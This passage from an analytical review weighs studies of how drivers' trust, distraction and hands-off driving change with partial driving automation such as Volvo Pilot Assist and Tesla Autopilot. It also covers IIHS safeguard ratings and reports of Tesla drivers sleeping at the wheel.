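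Groups A and B are easier to compare because they had the same training and recruitment rule. If smoother steering made drivers rely on the system more, group B should have used automation more than group A, but it did not. The effect of the second update is harder to judge. Group C was the most distracted despite having the strongest warnings, but it might have been more distracted without them. Its hands-free stretches with Pilot Assist averaged about four seconds, compared with 11 in group A's second half, and Volvo's representatives had expected the updates to shorten them. Drivers can also learn to satisfy a reminder without paying more attention, as IIHS found in a separate month-long trial with Teslas.

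Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) offered a further explanation in the journal version of the work, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Group C spent much more time on roads where Pilot Assist performs well, which may have encouraged distraction almost at once. Based on earlier research, they had not expected distraction to begin so soon.

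If they are right, group C may support the complacency view better than it first appears to. Its drivers averaged two hours each of recorded Pilot Assist use in the first two weeks, compared with ten minutes in group A. At that rate, a group C driver would have passed group A's experience for the whole month within about two days. Perhaps familiarity depends on hours of use rather than weeks, and group C had a cautious phase that ended before the first weekend. Or perhaps these nine people were just more willing to pick up a phone. The trial's two-week blocks are too long to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers could look for a cautious phase by examining each driver's first few hours separately.

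### Drivers used the system less

Drivers in all three groups used Pilot Assist less as the month went on. Total recorded hours fell from 22.0 to 9.5. People drove less overall in the second half, but Pilot Assist's share of their driving also fell, from 28% to 16%. After allowing for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that the odds of using either ACC or Pilot Assist fell by 10%.

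Drivers in groups A and B watched the road less when the system was on, but they also switched it on less. In group B, the percentage of Pilot Assist time spent distracted tripled, but drivers used the system so much less that their total distracted time with it on fell from about 11 minutes to nine. This fits poorly with a simple account in which reliance grows as trust grows.

Reagan and colleagues suspect that some people tried Pilot Assist cautiously, decided they did not want it, and stopped using it. If the careful drivers were the ones who stopped, average distraction among the remaining users would rise without anyone becoming complacent. The group percentages cannot rule this out. A fairer test would include only people who used the system for a reasonable time in both halves, but with groups of nine or ten, few might qualify.

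### The 2020 correction and the "six times" figure

IIHS first announced results from this project in November 2020, with 20 drivers rather than ten. Half drove the Volvo, and half drove a Range Rover Evoque that had ACC but no lane centring. After publication, the institute found that its analysts had made errors in coding the Volvo video. They recoded all of it and recalculated the results. The Range Rover data had no apparent errors, but the researchers dropped that data because they had not checked it in the same way. They said they would publish it separately.

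According to the original announcement, Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to be inattentive with Pilot Assist after a month as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. The correction raised these figures to three and 17. In its correction note, IIHS presents the 17 as growth over the month, but it probably mixes up two comparisons. In the 2024 preprint, group A's odds of driving hands-free in the second half were 17.4 times higher with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, while the growth over time was the 9.55 described above. The original 12 was also a comparison with manual driving.

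Some sources still give the uncorrected version. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Continued Use of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2020), an official summary from the week after the announcement, describes 20 volunteers and two kinds of car.

Krikorian cites IIHS for the statistic that drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month with ACC. This most likely comes from the dropped Range Rover data. In the 2020 announcement, Range Rover drivers looked at or picked up their phones more with ACC, and did so increasingly as they got used to it. Volvo drivers were less distracted with ACC than when driving manually, and this changed little over the month.

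The 2024 preprint contains a similar number. Group A's odds of manipulating a phone with ACC were 5.95 times higher in the second half than in the first, with an interval of 1.75 to 20.3. But this number is slightly less than six, concerns handling a phone rather than looking at one, and appeared years after the announcement. In the second half, these drivers manipulated their phones for only 1.1% of their ACC time, or about half a minute in total, which was a smaller share than in manual driving.

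Later work on ACC also doesn't give the claim much support. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022) studied ten drivers over four weeks in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, which is probably the promised analysis of the Range Rover group. The drivers' odds of being inattentive, defined as using electronics or having both hands off the wheel, rose more with ACC than in manual driving, but their odds of manipulating a phone rose only in manual driving. These results give some support to the idea that drivers relax as they get used to ACC, but the "six times" figure should not be used as evidence for it.

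### Owners and borrowers

A month is a short time in which to become complacent, so it is useful to compare short-term users with long-term owners. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) did this at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for the AAA Foundation, in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*. They used two sets of recordings from the Washington, D.C. area. The first covered people whom the institute followed in their own cars for about a year, and the analysis included 30 of them. The second covered 120 people who each borrowed a car for four weeks. All the cars could control speed and steering together.

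The owners were more distracted when the automation was on. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, their odds of doing any secondary task were 50% higher than when they drove without it, and their odds of doing something that needed their eyes or hands were 80% higher. They also looked away more often and for longer. The borrowers, by contrast, did more secondary tasks and looked away more when driving manually.

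Dunn and colleagues suggest that new users first go through a novelty phase, when they learn and test the system, and that overtrust may develop afterward. Borrowers had crashes and near-crashes at a higher rate with the automation on than with it off. The researchers thought this might fit their account, since the borrowers may have been exploring the system's limits. Among owners, the two rates did not differ significantly.

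The phases are a plausible interpretation, but the researchers did not observe anyone moving from one to the other, because the borrowers and owners were different people. The owners had chosen to buy the technology and had no formal training in it, while the borrowers received detailed instruction. The researchers also sampled the two groups' recordings differently. They matched each clip of an owner using the automation with a clip of the same owner driving at a similar speed, on the same day of the week and at the same time of day, with the automation available but off. They did not match the borrowers' clips this way, so differences in traffic or between drivers could account for some of the borrowers' results. None of the report's 14 research questions concerns how the owners changed during their year, although the recordings might have allowed the researchers to investigate that.

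The Volvo trial's drivers also had their cars for only four weeks. Much of the apparent conflict between their results and the borrowers' caution disappears when the trial is averaged over the whole month instead of split at the halfway point. Over the month, group A was distracted for about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual driving, and group B for about 11% and 12%. A monthly average can therefore make drivers look careful even if they were becoming less so. IIHS overstated the result in 2024 when it described all three groups as more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, because that was true of groups A and B only in the second half. Group C's results still conflict with the borrowers' caution, since that group was much more distracted with Pilot Assist throughout.

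Owners and borrowers may also switch the automation on because they already want to do something else. A driver who waits for Pilot Assist before unwrapping a sandwich will look more distracted with the system than without it, even if they eat in the car no more often than before. Something like this may have happened in group B, whose distraction with Pilot Assist tripled but whose distraction across all three modes went from about 12% of driving time to 11%. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that, other things being equal, doing such a task with the car's help should be safer than doing it without. They add that nobody has shown this, and that drivers may take on more tasks because they feel supported.

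Virginia Tech and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety have since begun a study that could help separate these explanations. The foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to use recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. The researchers intend to examine whether people turn the automation on when they are planning a distracting task or becoming drowsy. The study also uses newer cars, whereas most earlier research used the first versions of these systems.

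## The view that experience teaches drivers the system's limits

The weeks of driving that might make someone complacent also teach them what their car does badly. Drivers new to partial automation often expect too much of it, then revise their expectations when the car drifts wide in a tight curve or slows late for a merging truck. After a month or two, the driver trusts the system on an open highway but not in a construction zone, and takes over before the places where it performs poorly. This driver might look away from the road more often than a novice and still be safer, as long as they watch closely wherever the system tends to fail.

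This view is right only if experience corrects drivers' expectations and drivers act on what they learn. Dutch researchers tested whether expectations improve, and teams in Utah and Massachusetts recorded what drivers do.

### What one drive corrected

In *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars*, Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 106 employees of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, who had never driven or ridden in a Level 2 car. They answered the same questionnaire before a drive, straight after it, and two weeks later. The questionnaire described 12 situations and asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that the system could cope without them taking over. Each person drove for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and tried two cars from a fleet of 2016 Teslas, Mercedes and Volvos. An expert sat beside them, explained the features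 and prompted them to use them.

| Situation | Trust before | Trust after | Two weeks later | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average highway traffic | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 | All could cope |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 | All could cope |
| Curve on the highway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 | Sometimes left the lane in tight curves |
| Lane ends and the car must merge | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 | None could cope |
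| Deer crosses the highway | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 | None could detect animals |
| Following a motorcycle | 3.50 | 3.43 | 3.15 | Volvo warned that its system could not detect motorcycles |
| Speed limit drops | 3.71 | 3.30 | 3.37 | Only the Mercedes could adapt |

Trust rose where all the cars performed well and mostly fell where they performed badly. Average trust over all 12 situations fell only from 3.3 to 3.1, but the gap between the most and least trusted situations grew from 2.2 points to 2.8, and was still 2.6 two weeks later. In Lee and See's terms, the drivers' trust had better resolution. Trust fell most for curves, where most of the drivers had seen the car perform badly.

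Walker and colleagues also found better judgments about situations nobody had met on the road, such as the deer. They take this as a sign that using a system helps people reason about its other limits. The evidence for this is weaker, because every session began with a presentation on partial automation and the expert talked during the drive. People may have heard that the cars could not detect animals, and the study had no comparison group that heard the explanations but did not drive.

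Not every drop in trust is clearly an improvement. Trust in the system at night fell from 3.61 to 3.28, though no one had driven at night and the researchers give no evidence that these cars handled darkness badly. Trust in the system in heavy rain also fell, but the overall test for that situation gave p = 0.039, which is above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.004.

A short guided drive can therefore correct some expectations, and most of the correction lasts at least two weeks. Owners who learn alone over several months get far more practice but no expert guidance.

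### The Utah study

Strayer, Cooper and colleagues at the University of Utah followed new users for longer in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023), a project for the AAA Foundation. They recruited 30 drivers aged 18 to 55 who had never used Level 2 automation and who commuted on a highway for at least 40 minutes a day. Fourteen drove a Tesla, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac with Super Cruise. After 90 minutes of training, each driver completed a five-hour test session, commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, and then repeated the session.

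In both sessions, participants drove two interstates near Salt Lake City with a researcher in the car, once manually and once with the automation on. I-15 is straight and busy, with five lanes each way and an average speed limit of 75 mph. I-80 winds through mountains, with two or three lanes each way and an average speed limit of 60 mph.

The team measured how much of the driver's attention was in use with the Detection Response Task. A small device taped to the driver's forearm vibrates every three to five seconds. The driver wears a button on one index finger and presses it against the steering wheel as soon as they feel the vibration. People have limited attention, so the more of it driving takes up, the longer they need to respond. The researchers discard any press within 100 milliseconds, count anything slower than 2,500 milliseconds as a miss, and compare average response times across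 conditions. As a check, the team also ran the task in a parked car, where drivers took 354 milliseconds on average, compared with 450 when driving.

| Road and mode | First session | After 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| I-15, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| I-15, automation on | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |
| I-80, automation on | 483 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, even though it should reduce their work. Strayer and colleagues conclude that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road than in manual driving. With practice, the extra delay fell from 45 milliseconds to 20 on I-15, but only from 48 to 45 on I-80. This looks like sensible adaptation if drivers relaxed on I-15, the easier road, and stayed watchful on I-80. But I-15 carried heavy traffic at 75 mph, and within two months drivers were paying less attention to it,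 as the complacency view predicts.

Both interpretations assume that the extra attention went to the road, but response times only show how busy a driver is, whatever the cause. Some of the delay in the first session may have come from working out unfamiliar controls, and drivers would be no less safe as that wore off. Drowsiness also slows responses. The statistics probably overstate how certain the results are, because the model allowed some drivers to be faster than others overall but assumed that automation and practice affected everyone equally. That assumption is risky when more than 58,000 vibrations are spread across only 30 people.

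The team also recorded electrical activity in the brain (EEG). Frontal theta, activity at 4–8 Hz near the front of the head, tends to rise with mental effort. Parietal alpha, activity at 8–12 Hz further back, tends to rise when people stop paying attention to what they see. If drivers had stopped watching, their alpha activity should have been higher with the automation on, particularly after weeks of practice. The researchers found no effect of automation or practice on either measure. This is only weak evidence against the idea that drivers had stopped watching, because the EEG was poor at distinguishing between driving conditions.

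### When drivers switched the system on

Cameras filmed the commutes between the two sessions. The researchers had told drivers to use the automation on interstates as often as they felt comfortable, and the drivers used it for more than 70% of their interstate driving. This share showed no clear trend over the weeks.

The study's best evidence that drivers adapted sensibly is that they used the automation less in poor conditions. Coders watching the video counted these conditions, which included slow traffic, bad weather, roadworks and emergency vehicles. Drivers used the automation most when there were none, less when there was one, and least when there were two or more. Bad weather can make these systems switch off, but the coders rarely saw this happen, so the lower use seems to have been mostly the drivers' choice.

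It is less clear that experience taught drivers to prefer using the system in easy conditions. Strayer and colleagues do not report whether this preference grew over time. In surveys, drivers' agreement that they left the system off in heavy traffic rose from 3.20 to 3.35 out of 5, a change small enough to be due to chance. Their agreement that they left it off on hilly or curvy roads fell slightly. They may have been cautious from the start, perhaps because of their training. Leaving the system off in slow traffic, the most common of the poor conditions, does not clearly show well-calibrated trust either, since a mistake at low speed usually does less harm.

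The study's design also helps explain why drivers often look more distracted with automation on. The researchers told drivers not to use it on one randomly chosen day each week, which let them compare automated driving with both chosen and required manual driving. Drivers texted more with automation on than when they had chosen to drive manually, but not detectably more than on the days when they had to drive manually.

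The likely reason is that drivers take over when the road gets difficult, and put their phones down for the same reason. Comparing automated driving only with manual driving that drivers chose, as in the Volvo trial, may overstate how much distraction the automation causes, because some of it may be due to easier roads. Still, with only 30 drivers, the researchers could have missed a real difference.

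Texting became more common over the weeks, both on days with automation and on days without it. Strayer and colleagues therefore suspect that drivers were getting comfortable in a borrowed car rather than relying too much on its automation. One of their tables marks total secondary tasks as growing at different rates with and without automation, but the test value printed beside that result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3, so the mark looks like a misprint.

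### Trust and attention warnings both rose

Drivers also rated their trust in the automation four times, from shortly after they took the car home until the end of the study. Among the 20 who completed every survey, their average trust rating rose steadily from 3.25 to 3.75 out of 5. Over time, they also found the system more useful and driving less stressful.

Drivers can come to trust a system more without trusting it blindly. Walker and colleagues describe an earlier simulator experiment in which a truck cut in front of drivers who were using ACC. Those who braked before it reached their lane reported high trust in how they worked with the ACC, but not in the ACC itself. The Utah drivers may have gained confidence in the same way, but the surveys cannot show this because, unlike the Dutch questionnaire, they did not measure trust in particular situations.

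Attention warnings became more frequent over the same weeks, which supports the complacency view. The Cadillac's warnings depended on the driver's gaze, while the other cars' warnings depended on steering force. Among drivers who received any warnings, the rate ranged from about one every half hour to almost two a minute. Some drivers treated the warnings as a nuisance and silenced them with gentle pressure on the wheel.

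Strayer and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign of more relaxed monitoring, but also suggest that drivers were exploring the system's limits. Both could be true. A driver who knows how long a Volvo will allow a loose grip has learned something about the system, but not where it will fail to brake. The results for the later weeks also come from fewer drivers, since the researchers had footage of 30 in the second week and only 12 in the eighth.

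Drivers gave mixed reports about their own attention. Over time, they agreed more that they did things unrelated to driving while the automation was on, and the average rose from 2.60 to 3.25. They also agreed slightly more that they were "totally focused on the road". These answers are hard to reconcile unless drivers were choosing when to do other things. At the end of the study, 69% said they would not feel comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely. But 55% said they would rely on it heavily if they were tired or distracted, which is when they would be least able to supervise it.

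### The 2019 Autopilot analysis

An older MIT result seemed to support the learning view more strongly. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues used Tesla recordings from the AVT study to argue that drivers maintained "functional vigilance". The term covers both noticing critical events and judging when to drive and when to supervise Autopilot, as The Drive explains in *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*.

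The recordings came from 21 Teslas that covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot. The team examined 18,928 system disengagements, some by the driver and some by Autopilot. Annotators labelled 8,729 of these as "tricky situations", meaning they could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed each one until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. A response that took more than one second counted as late, according to Business Insider.

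The researchers found no late responses. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology forum Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted quickly in 4.5%, with the remaining 4.9% classed as "other".

Fridman's team offered two explanations. Drivers had learned Autopilot's limits by using it, often in places it was not designed for, and problems were common enough to stop them trusting it too much. The figures work out to at least one tricky situation every 13 miles on Autopilot, which makes this plausible. One person who replied to Rei claimed to be a driver in the study and said they had learned that Autopilot coped badly with the crest of a rise, and that they watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

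The main problem with the result is that the researchers looked only at moments when Autopilot switched off. Their sample includes every time an alert driver took over early, but omits any time a driver missed a hazard, Autopilot stayed on, and the hazard happened to move out of the way. The absence of late responses is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. It is still some evidence, because Autopilot sometimes switched itself off, which could have caught an inattentive driver unprepared.

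The drivers were also early Tesla owners who had volunteered, some through Tesla forums. The Drive's Edward Niedermeyer, who acknowledged a personal dispute with Fridman, argued that such enthusiasts might drive carefully to make Autopilot look good. The person who replied to Rei said they remembered the cameras and paid extra attention only about 1% of the time, but people are poor judges of this. Fridman's team warned against applying the result to all Autopilot users or to other systems.

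In 2021, Morando and colleagues analysed glances in the AVT data and, according to Electrek's summary, found that drivers paid noticeably less attention when Autopilot was on. This is consistent with the earlier result, because drivers can look away more on quiet stretches and still look up in time for the problems they expect.

### Limits that drivers have not met

Experience is less likely to teach drivers about problems they do not expect. A driver whose car wobbles in curves can notice the problem on every commute. Driving a Mach-E does not reveal its 65 mph rule for stationary vehicles until the car encounters a stationary vehicle, and a rare failure may not occur in months of driving.

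The Dutch results show the same gap. Straight after their drive, participants rated their trust in the cars to follow a motorcycle at 3.43 out of 5, almost as high as before. Walker and colleagues cite tests in which collision warning systems failed to detect motorcycles adequately in more than 40% of cases, compared with about 4% for cars. Trust in this situation fell over the next two weeks, but the researchers could not say whether the drive caused this. Participants also remained fairly confident that the cars would adapt to a lower speed limit, though most had not had a chance to test it.

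Even problems that drivers encounter may not change their trust. *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation*, another study of Level 2 driving on real roads, found that neither driving conditions nor conflicts between the driver and the automation affected trust. In Utah, drivers rated how much they agreed that they were surprised by how often the system malfunctioned or shut off. Their agreement fell from 3.15 to 2.95, a change that could easily be due to chance. If they had learned when to expect these events, their surprise would probably have faded more.

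Partial knowledge could also make drivers overconfident. Someone who can list five places where their car struggles may assume it is safe everywhere else. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who publicised the 2019 MIT result, has said that serious Autopilot crashes almost always involve experienced users. The Drive quoted him blaming complacency and drivers "thinking they know more about Autopilot than they do". This is weak evidence that experience is dangerous, because experienced users probably drive most of the miles and would have most of the crashes even if they were as careful as beginners. But it suggests that experience leaves some drivers with false beliefs about the system.

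If drivers learn a system's limits from its frequent small failures, they will learn less from a better system. This brings the learning view close to Krikorian's warning about machines that work almost perfectly. Drivers would have to learn the remaining limits from someone else. Walker and colleagues recommend that buyers take a drive with a dealer or another person who knows the system fully, but this can help only if the carmaker has told the dealer about the limits.

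## The view that the car's safeguards shape behaviour more than trust does

Drivers who use partial automation every day learn how well the car drives and how its safeguards respond when they let go of the wheel or look away. If drivers mostly learn what the car enforces, those safeguards should explain their behaviour better than trust does.

One argument for this view is that safeguards give drivers more feedback than failures do. The early Autopilot owners in the 2019 MIT analysis met a tricky situation about every 13 miles, while drivers in a later Autopilot study received an attention alert about every three miles. Alerts are also easier to learn from because they follow from the driver's own behaviour and stop once the driver responds, whereas a failure depends on the traffic and may not happen the same way again.

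A carmaker can also change what drivers do without changing how much they trust the car. If Ford sent the commuter's Mach-E an update that removed its hands-free mode, she would trust the steering as much as before, but she would hold the wheel.

### How the safeguards work

No car can measure attention directly, so carmakers rely on signs of it. A torque sensor detects only turning force on the steering wheel, so it can miss a hand that is resting still, and it doesn't detect where the driver is looking. Some carmakers use touch-sensitive wheels, which register contact without any turning. A gaze camera can detect a long look at a phone.

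When the sensors detect a lapse in attention, the car begins a series of reminders. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that these usually start mildly because a sudden alarm would annoy drivers and might make them swerve or brake hard. If the driver does not respond, the car adds sounds or vibrations, since someone who is looking elsewhere won't see a message on a screen. Engineers call this build-up escalation.

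The attention warning in the 2020 Tesla Model 3 had four stages. The first was silent, with a flashing blue light, a small icon of grey hands on a wheel, and a message telling the driver to apply slight force to the wheel. In the second, the hands turned red, the light flashed faster and a tone sounded. The third stage had two tones. In the last, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and the driver lost access to Autopilot for the rest of the drive. The sequence sometimes skipped stages.

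Carmakers add slowdowns and lockouts because some drivers ignore reminders that have no consequences. During a slowdown, most cars keep steering within the lane while they slow to a crawl or a stop, and some call for help. A lockout prevents the driver from restarting the automation for a set time or until the next drive. Regular users find lockouts far more unpleasant than reminders, so a driver who knows that ignoring reminders can lead to a lockout has good reason to respond before then.

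### A month with Autopilot

Mueller's team, from IIHS and MIT, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. The participants were aged 25 to 58, and 12 were men. After an hour and a half of training, each borrowed a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The cars had cabin cameras, but Autopilot did not yet use them to monitor drivers and relied on steering torque instead.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts. Of these, 3,786 ended at the first stage and 72 escalated, including 16 that ended in a lockout. Annotators used video from the ten seconds before and after each alert to record where drivers looked, where their hands were and what else they were doing. The rates below are the researchers' estimates, which account for differences between drivers.

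| Week | First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | Number of lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage alerts became 26% more frequent and escalated alerts became 64% less frequent. The estimate for escalated alerts is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the decrease of 23% to 83%.

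Drivers also behaved differently around first-stage alerts. The share of time they had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent on non-driving activities, such as eating or using a phone, rose by 9 points. Off-road glances also rose by 9 points, but glances at the car's screen, which the researchers counted separately, fell by 8 points, so drivers seem to have watched the road about as much as before. Perhaps they spent less time reading the alerts once they knew them.

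In the journal version, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) conclude that people learned to respond to alerts more quickly. The average length of first-stage alerts did fall, from 3.45 seconds to 3.08. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about as long to put a hand back in the fourth week (2.81 seconds) as in the first (2.77). The alerts may have become shorter because drivers who were already touching the wheel learned to move it enough for the sensor. After an alert ended, drivers did become about a second quicker to let go again.

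The torque sensor also makes the alert counts hard to interpret. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. Applying these percentages to the weekly rates gives roughly 50 hands-off alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 190 in the fourth. The total alert rate rose by only a quarter because drivers set off fewer alerts by holding the wheel too still.

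Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on afterwards, in two cases after only two seconds, so they may not have understood the message. The video showed hand position for only nine lockouts, and in eight of these the driver was touching the wheel when the first alert began. Some of these drivers may have been confused about what the sensor required, though they had also let several alerts go by.

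### Why both sides can claim the result

The fall in escalations and lockouts supports the idea that safeguards shape behaviour. Mueller told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior". Alerts were less likely to escalate when drivers spent more time with both hands on the wheel, as expected with a torque sensor. Where drivers looked made no clear difference, but the researchers had only 30 escalated alerts with complete video, so they could easily have missed an effect.

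The same drivers let go of the wheel more and did more things unrelated to driving, which people who worry about complacency can cite as evidence. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, thought such systems could train drivers to believe that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel".

Both readings fit if drivers replaced long lapses with short ones. Multiplying the weekly alert rates by the average durations gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in the first week and 17 in the fourth, but the alerts in the fourth week were shorter and more frequent. This may be an improvement, because longer lapses carry a greater crash risk. But IIHS warns that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The researchers also examined only the footage around alerts, so they could not tell whether drivers became less attentive over whole trips.

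The study also gives good reason to doubt that safeguards fully explain drivers' behaviour. All 14 people drove the same model with much the same alerts, but the number they received varied widely, with an average of 276 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 381. Some of this was because they drove different distances on Autopilot, but one person had 12 of the 16 lockouts, which suggests that drivers also responded differently to the same safeguards.

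The drivers' behaviour also changed during the month, although the basic design of the alerts apparently did not. The safeguards set limits, but drivers' trust, boredom or knowledge of the alerts must have affected how close they came to those limits. Mueller and colleagues did not report how much the drivers trusted Autopilot, so their study cannot separate these causes. They also did not examine the effect of Tesla's software updates, though the cars ran 12 versions during the study.

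### Letting drivers steer along with the car

Alerts and lockouts respond to drivers who have already stopped paying attention. Carmakers can also design the steering so that drivers have more reason to stay involved. Some systems leave lane centring active when the driver steers within the lane, a design IIHS calls cooperative steering. Others suspend it, and the driver must then reactivate it or wait for it to resume.

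Mueller surveyed 1,260 regular users of partial automation for IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist had cooperative steering, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise did not. Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's position in a car of their own brand and said what they would do. One video showed an empty road. In another, the car passed a pickup and trailer whose tires were touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup weaved in and out of its lane before the car passed it.

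For the empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel. Owners with cooperative steering were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off when passing the steady pickup, and 48% less likely when passing the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26% for the steady pickup and 29% for the weaving one.

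Most owners thought their system had cooperative steering, whether or not it did. Their answers therefore varied more with the car's actual design than with their beliefs about it, which supports the safeguards view. Mueller suggested that people become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system each time they do.

These answers are stated intentions rather than recorded driving, and Tesla and GM owners may have trusted their systems more to begin with. Being allowed to let go of the wheel probably does not explain the whole difference, since each group included one hands-free system and one hands-on system.

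### The safeguard ratings

IIHS published its first ratings of these safeguards in March 2024, in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*. Engineers acted as inattentive drivers, on a closed track where possible, and recorded how each car responded. IIHS rated only one of the 14 systems, Lexus Teammate, acceptable. It rated one GM system and one Nissan system marginal, and the other 11 poor, including those on the Ford Mustang Mach-E, Tesla Model 3 and Volvo S90.

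| Area | What IIHS requires | Systems that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects when the driver's eyes are off the road or their hands are not ready to steer | None |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown before 20 seconds | Lexus Teammate, both Ford systems, GM Super Cruise |
| Emergency procedures | A slowdown within 35 seconds, a call for help, and a lockout for the rest of the drive | GM Super Cruise |
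| Safety features | Seat belt fastened, with automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention on | Lexus Teammate, GM Super Cruise, Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 |

IIHS also requires that drivers start or confirm every lane change and that lane centring stay on when they steer within the lane. Super Cruise met neither requirement, which helps explain why it was rated only marginal despite strong results on other criteria. A car can therefore have strict alerts and still give drivers little reason to take part in driving.

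IIHS expected rapid improvement, because carmakers could fix some of the faults with software updates. It appears not to have published another round of results since 2024, so some of its findings are probably out of date. The Tesla tests, for example, used software from before a December 2023 recall. IIHS does not require good safeguards for its basic 2026 safety award, Top Safety Pick. According to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), that award depends on crash tests, headlights and pedestrian crash prevention.

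A good rating shows that a car can detect and interrupt inattention in a test, but not that its owners will crash less. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* (June 2026), IIHS's Jessica Jermakian said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology".

### Eyes on the road without attention

The main objection to relying on safeguards is that they can keep drivers looking at the road without making them pay attention to it. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. A gaze camera may not distinguish a driver watching a truck merge from one who is staring through the windscreen while planning dinner.

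Alerts can also briefly take drivers' eyes off the road. In the Tesla study, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert, 56% during it and 74% after it. The drop during the alert occurred mostly because drivers looked at the screen that displayed it. Stronger reminders do not guarantee less distraction either. In the Volvo trial by Reagan and colleagues, the group with the strongest warnings was also the most distracted.

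Even an attentive driver may not be able to prevent a crash. NHTSA is investigating Teslas that ran red lights with Full Self-Driving on, and will examine whether drivers had a warning or enough time to respond. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, describes a related problem with Tesla's advertising, which has promoted the system to older people as a way to keep their independence and in one case featured a 93-year-old. Older drivers with slow reactions could keep their eyes on the road, as the camera requires, and still take over too late.

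Monitoring may still prevent the worst lapses. A driver reading a phone has little chance of noticing a stopped car, whereas someone daydreaming with their eyes ahead might notice it. But gaze becomes a less useful measure of attention once the car enforces where drivers look. If a new camera makes drivers look at the road more, researchers cannot assume that those drivers trust the automation less or are thinking harder about the traffic.

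### The dispute over sleeping Tesla drivers

In 2026, NBC News identified 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. Seventeen dated from that year, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reported that the network also found 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner who sleeps while Full Self-Driving is running told NBC, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

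Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary in September to ask whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's camera monitoring and what findings would lead it to seek a recall. According to his office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), NHTSA had already found Autopilot's safeguards too weak for the amount of control it took over the car. In 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles to strengthen those safeguards.

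Krishnamoorthi also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla reportedly introduced in a 2025 update. He argued that it encourages people to use the system just when they are less able to supervise it. A drowsy person who is going to keep driving anyway may be safer with the car's help, but stopping would be safer still, and the message could make drivers less likely to stop.

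The videos cannot show how common sleeping is. People who post them are unlikely to be typical, some may be pretending, and nobody has counted the drivers whom the alerts woke. Police have caught some drivers sleeping, however. Fadilpasic (2026) reports in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* that Ontario police stopped a Model Y in Ottawa in November and charged its driver, whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel.

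The owner's remark about the taboo supports the complacency view, since he relaxed as the system improved. But he could keep sleeping only because the car's safeguards did not stop him. Some owners told NBC they had found ways around the cabin camera, which suggests that trust or a wish to sleep can lead drivers to bypass a weak safeguard.

Tesla has loosened some of its monitoring. In December 2025, Elon Musk said that version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text "depending on context of surrounding traffic", Electrek reported. Texting while driving is illegal in nearly all US states (Fortune, 2025). If safeguards shape behaviour more than trust does, texting should have risen soon after the update.

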